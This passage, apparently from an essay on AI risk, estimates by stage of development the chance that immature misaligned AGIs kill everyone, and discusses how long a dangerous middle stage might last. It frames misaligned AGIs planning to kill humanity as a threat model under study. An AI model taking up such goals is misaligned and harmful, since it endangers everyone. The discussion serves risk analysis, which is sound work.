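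This scenario might not keep getting more likely as AGIs improve, because their foresight might improve too. The table below keeps the pessimist's figures for misalignment, cooperation and killing everyone, and changes only the other two factors.

| Stage of development | AGI is still immature | An immature AGI is able to kill everyone | Chance of the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 1% | 0.3% |
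| Middle | 50% | 20% | 3.6% |
| Late | 5% | 80% | 1.4% |

The scenario is most likely in the middle stage, when AGIs have become dangerous but many still have poor judgment. By the late stage, nearly all misaligned AGIs are mature, and the main danger comes from patient planning.

How long the middle stage lasts depends on which abilities improve first. It could be long if lethal skills are easier to train than judgment about distant consequences, which a computer can't check. It could be very short if AI systems soon take over most AI research and produce a superintelligence within months, as Christiano thinks they might.
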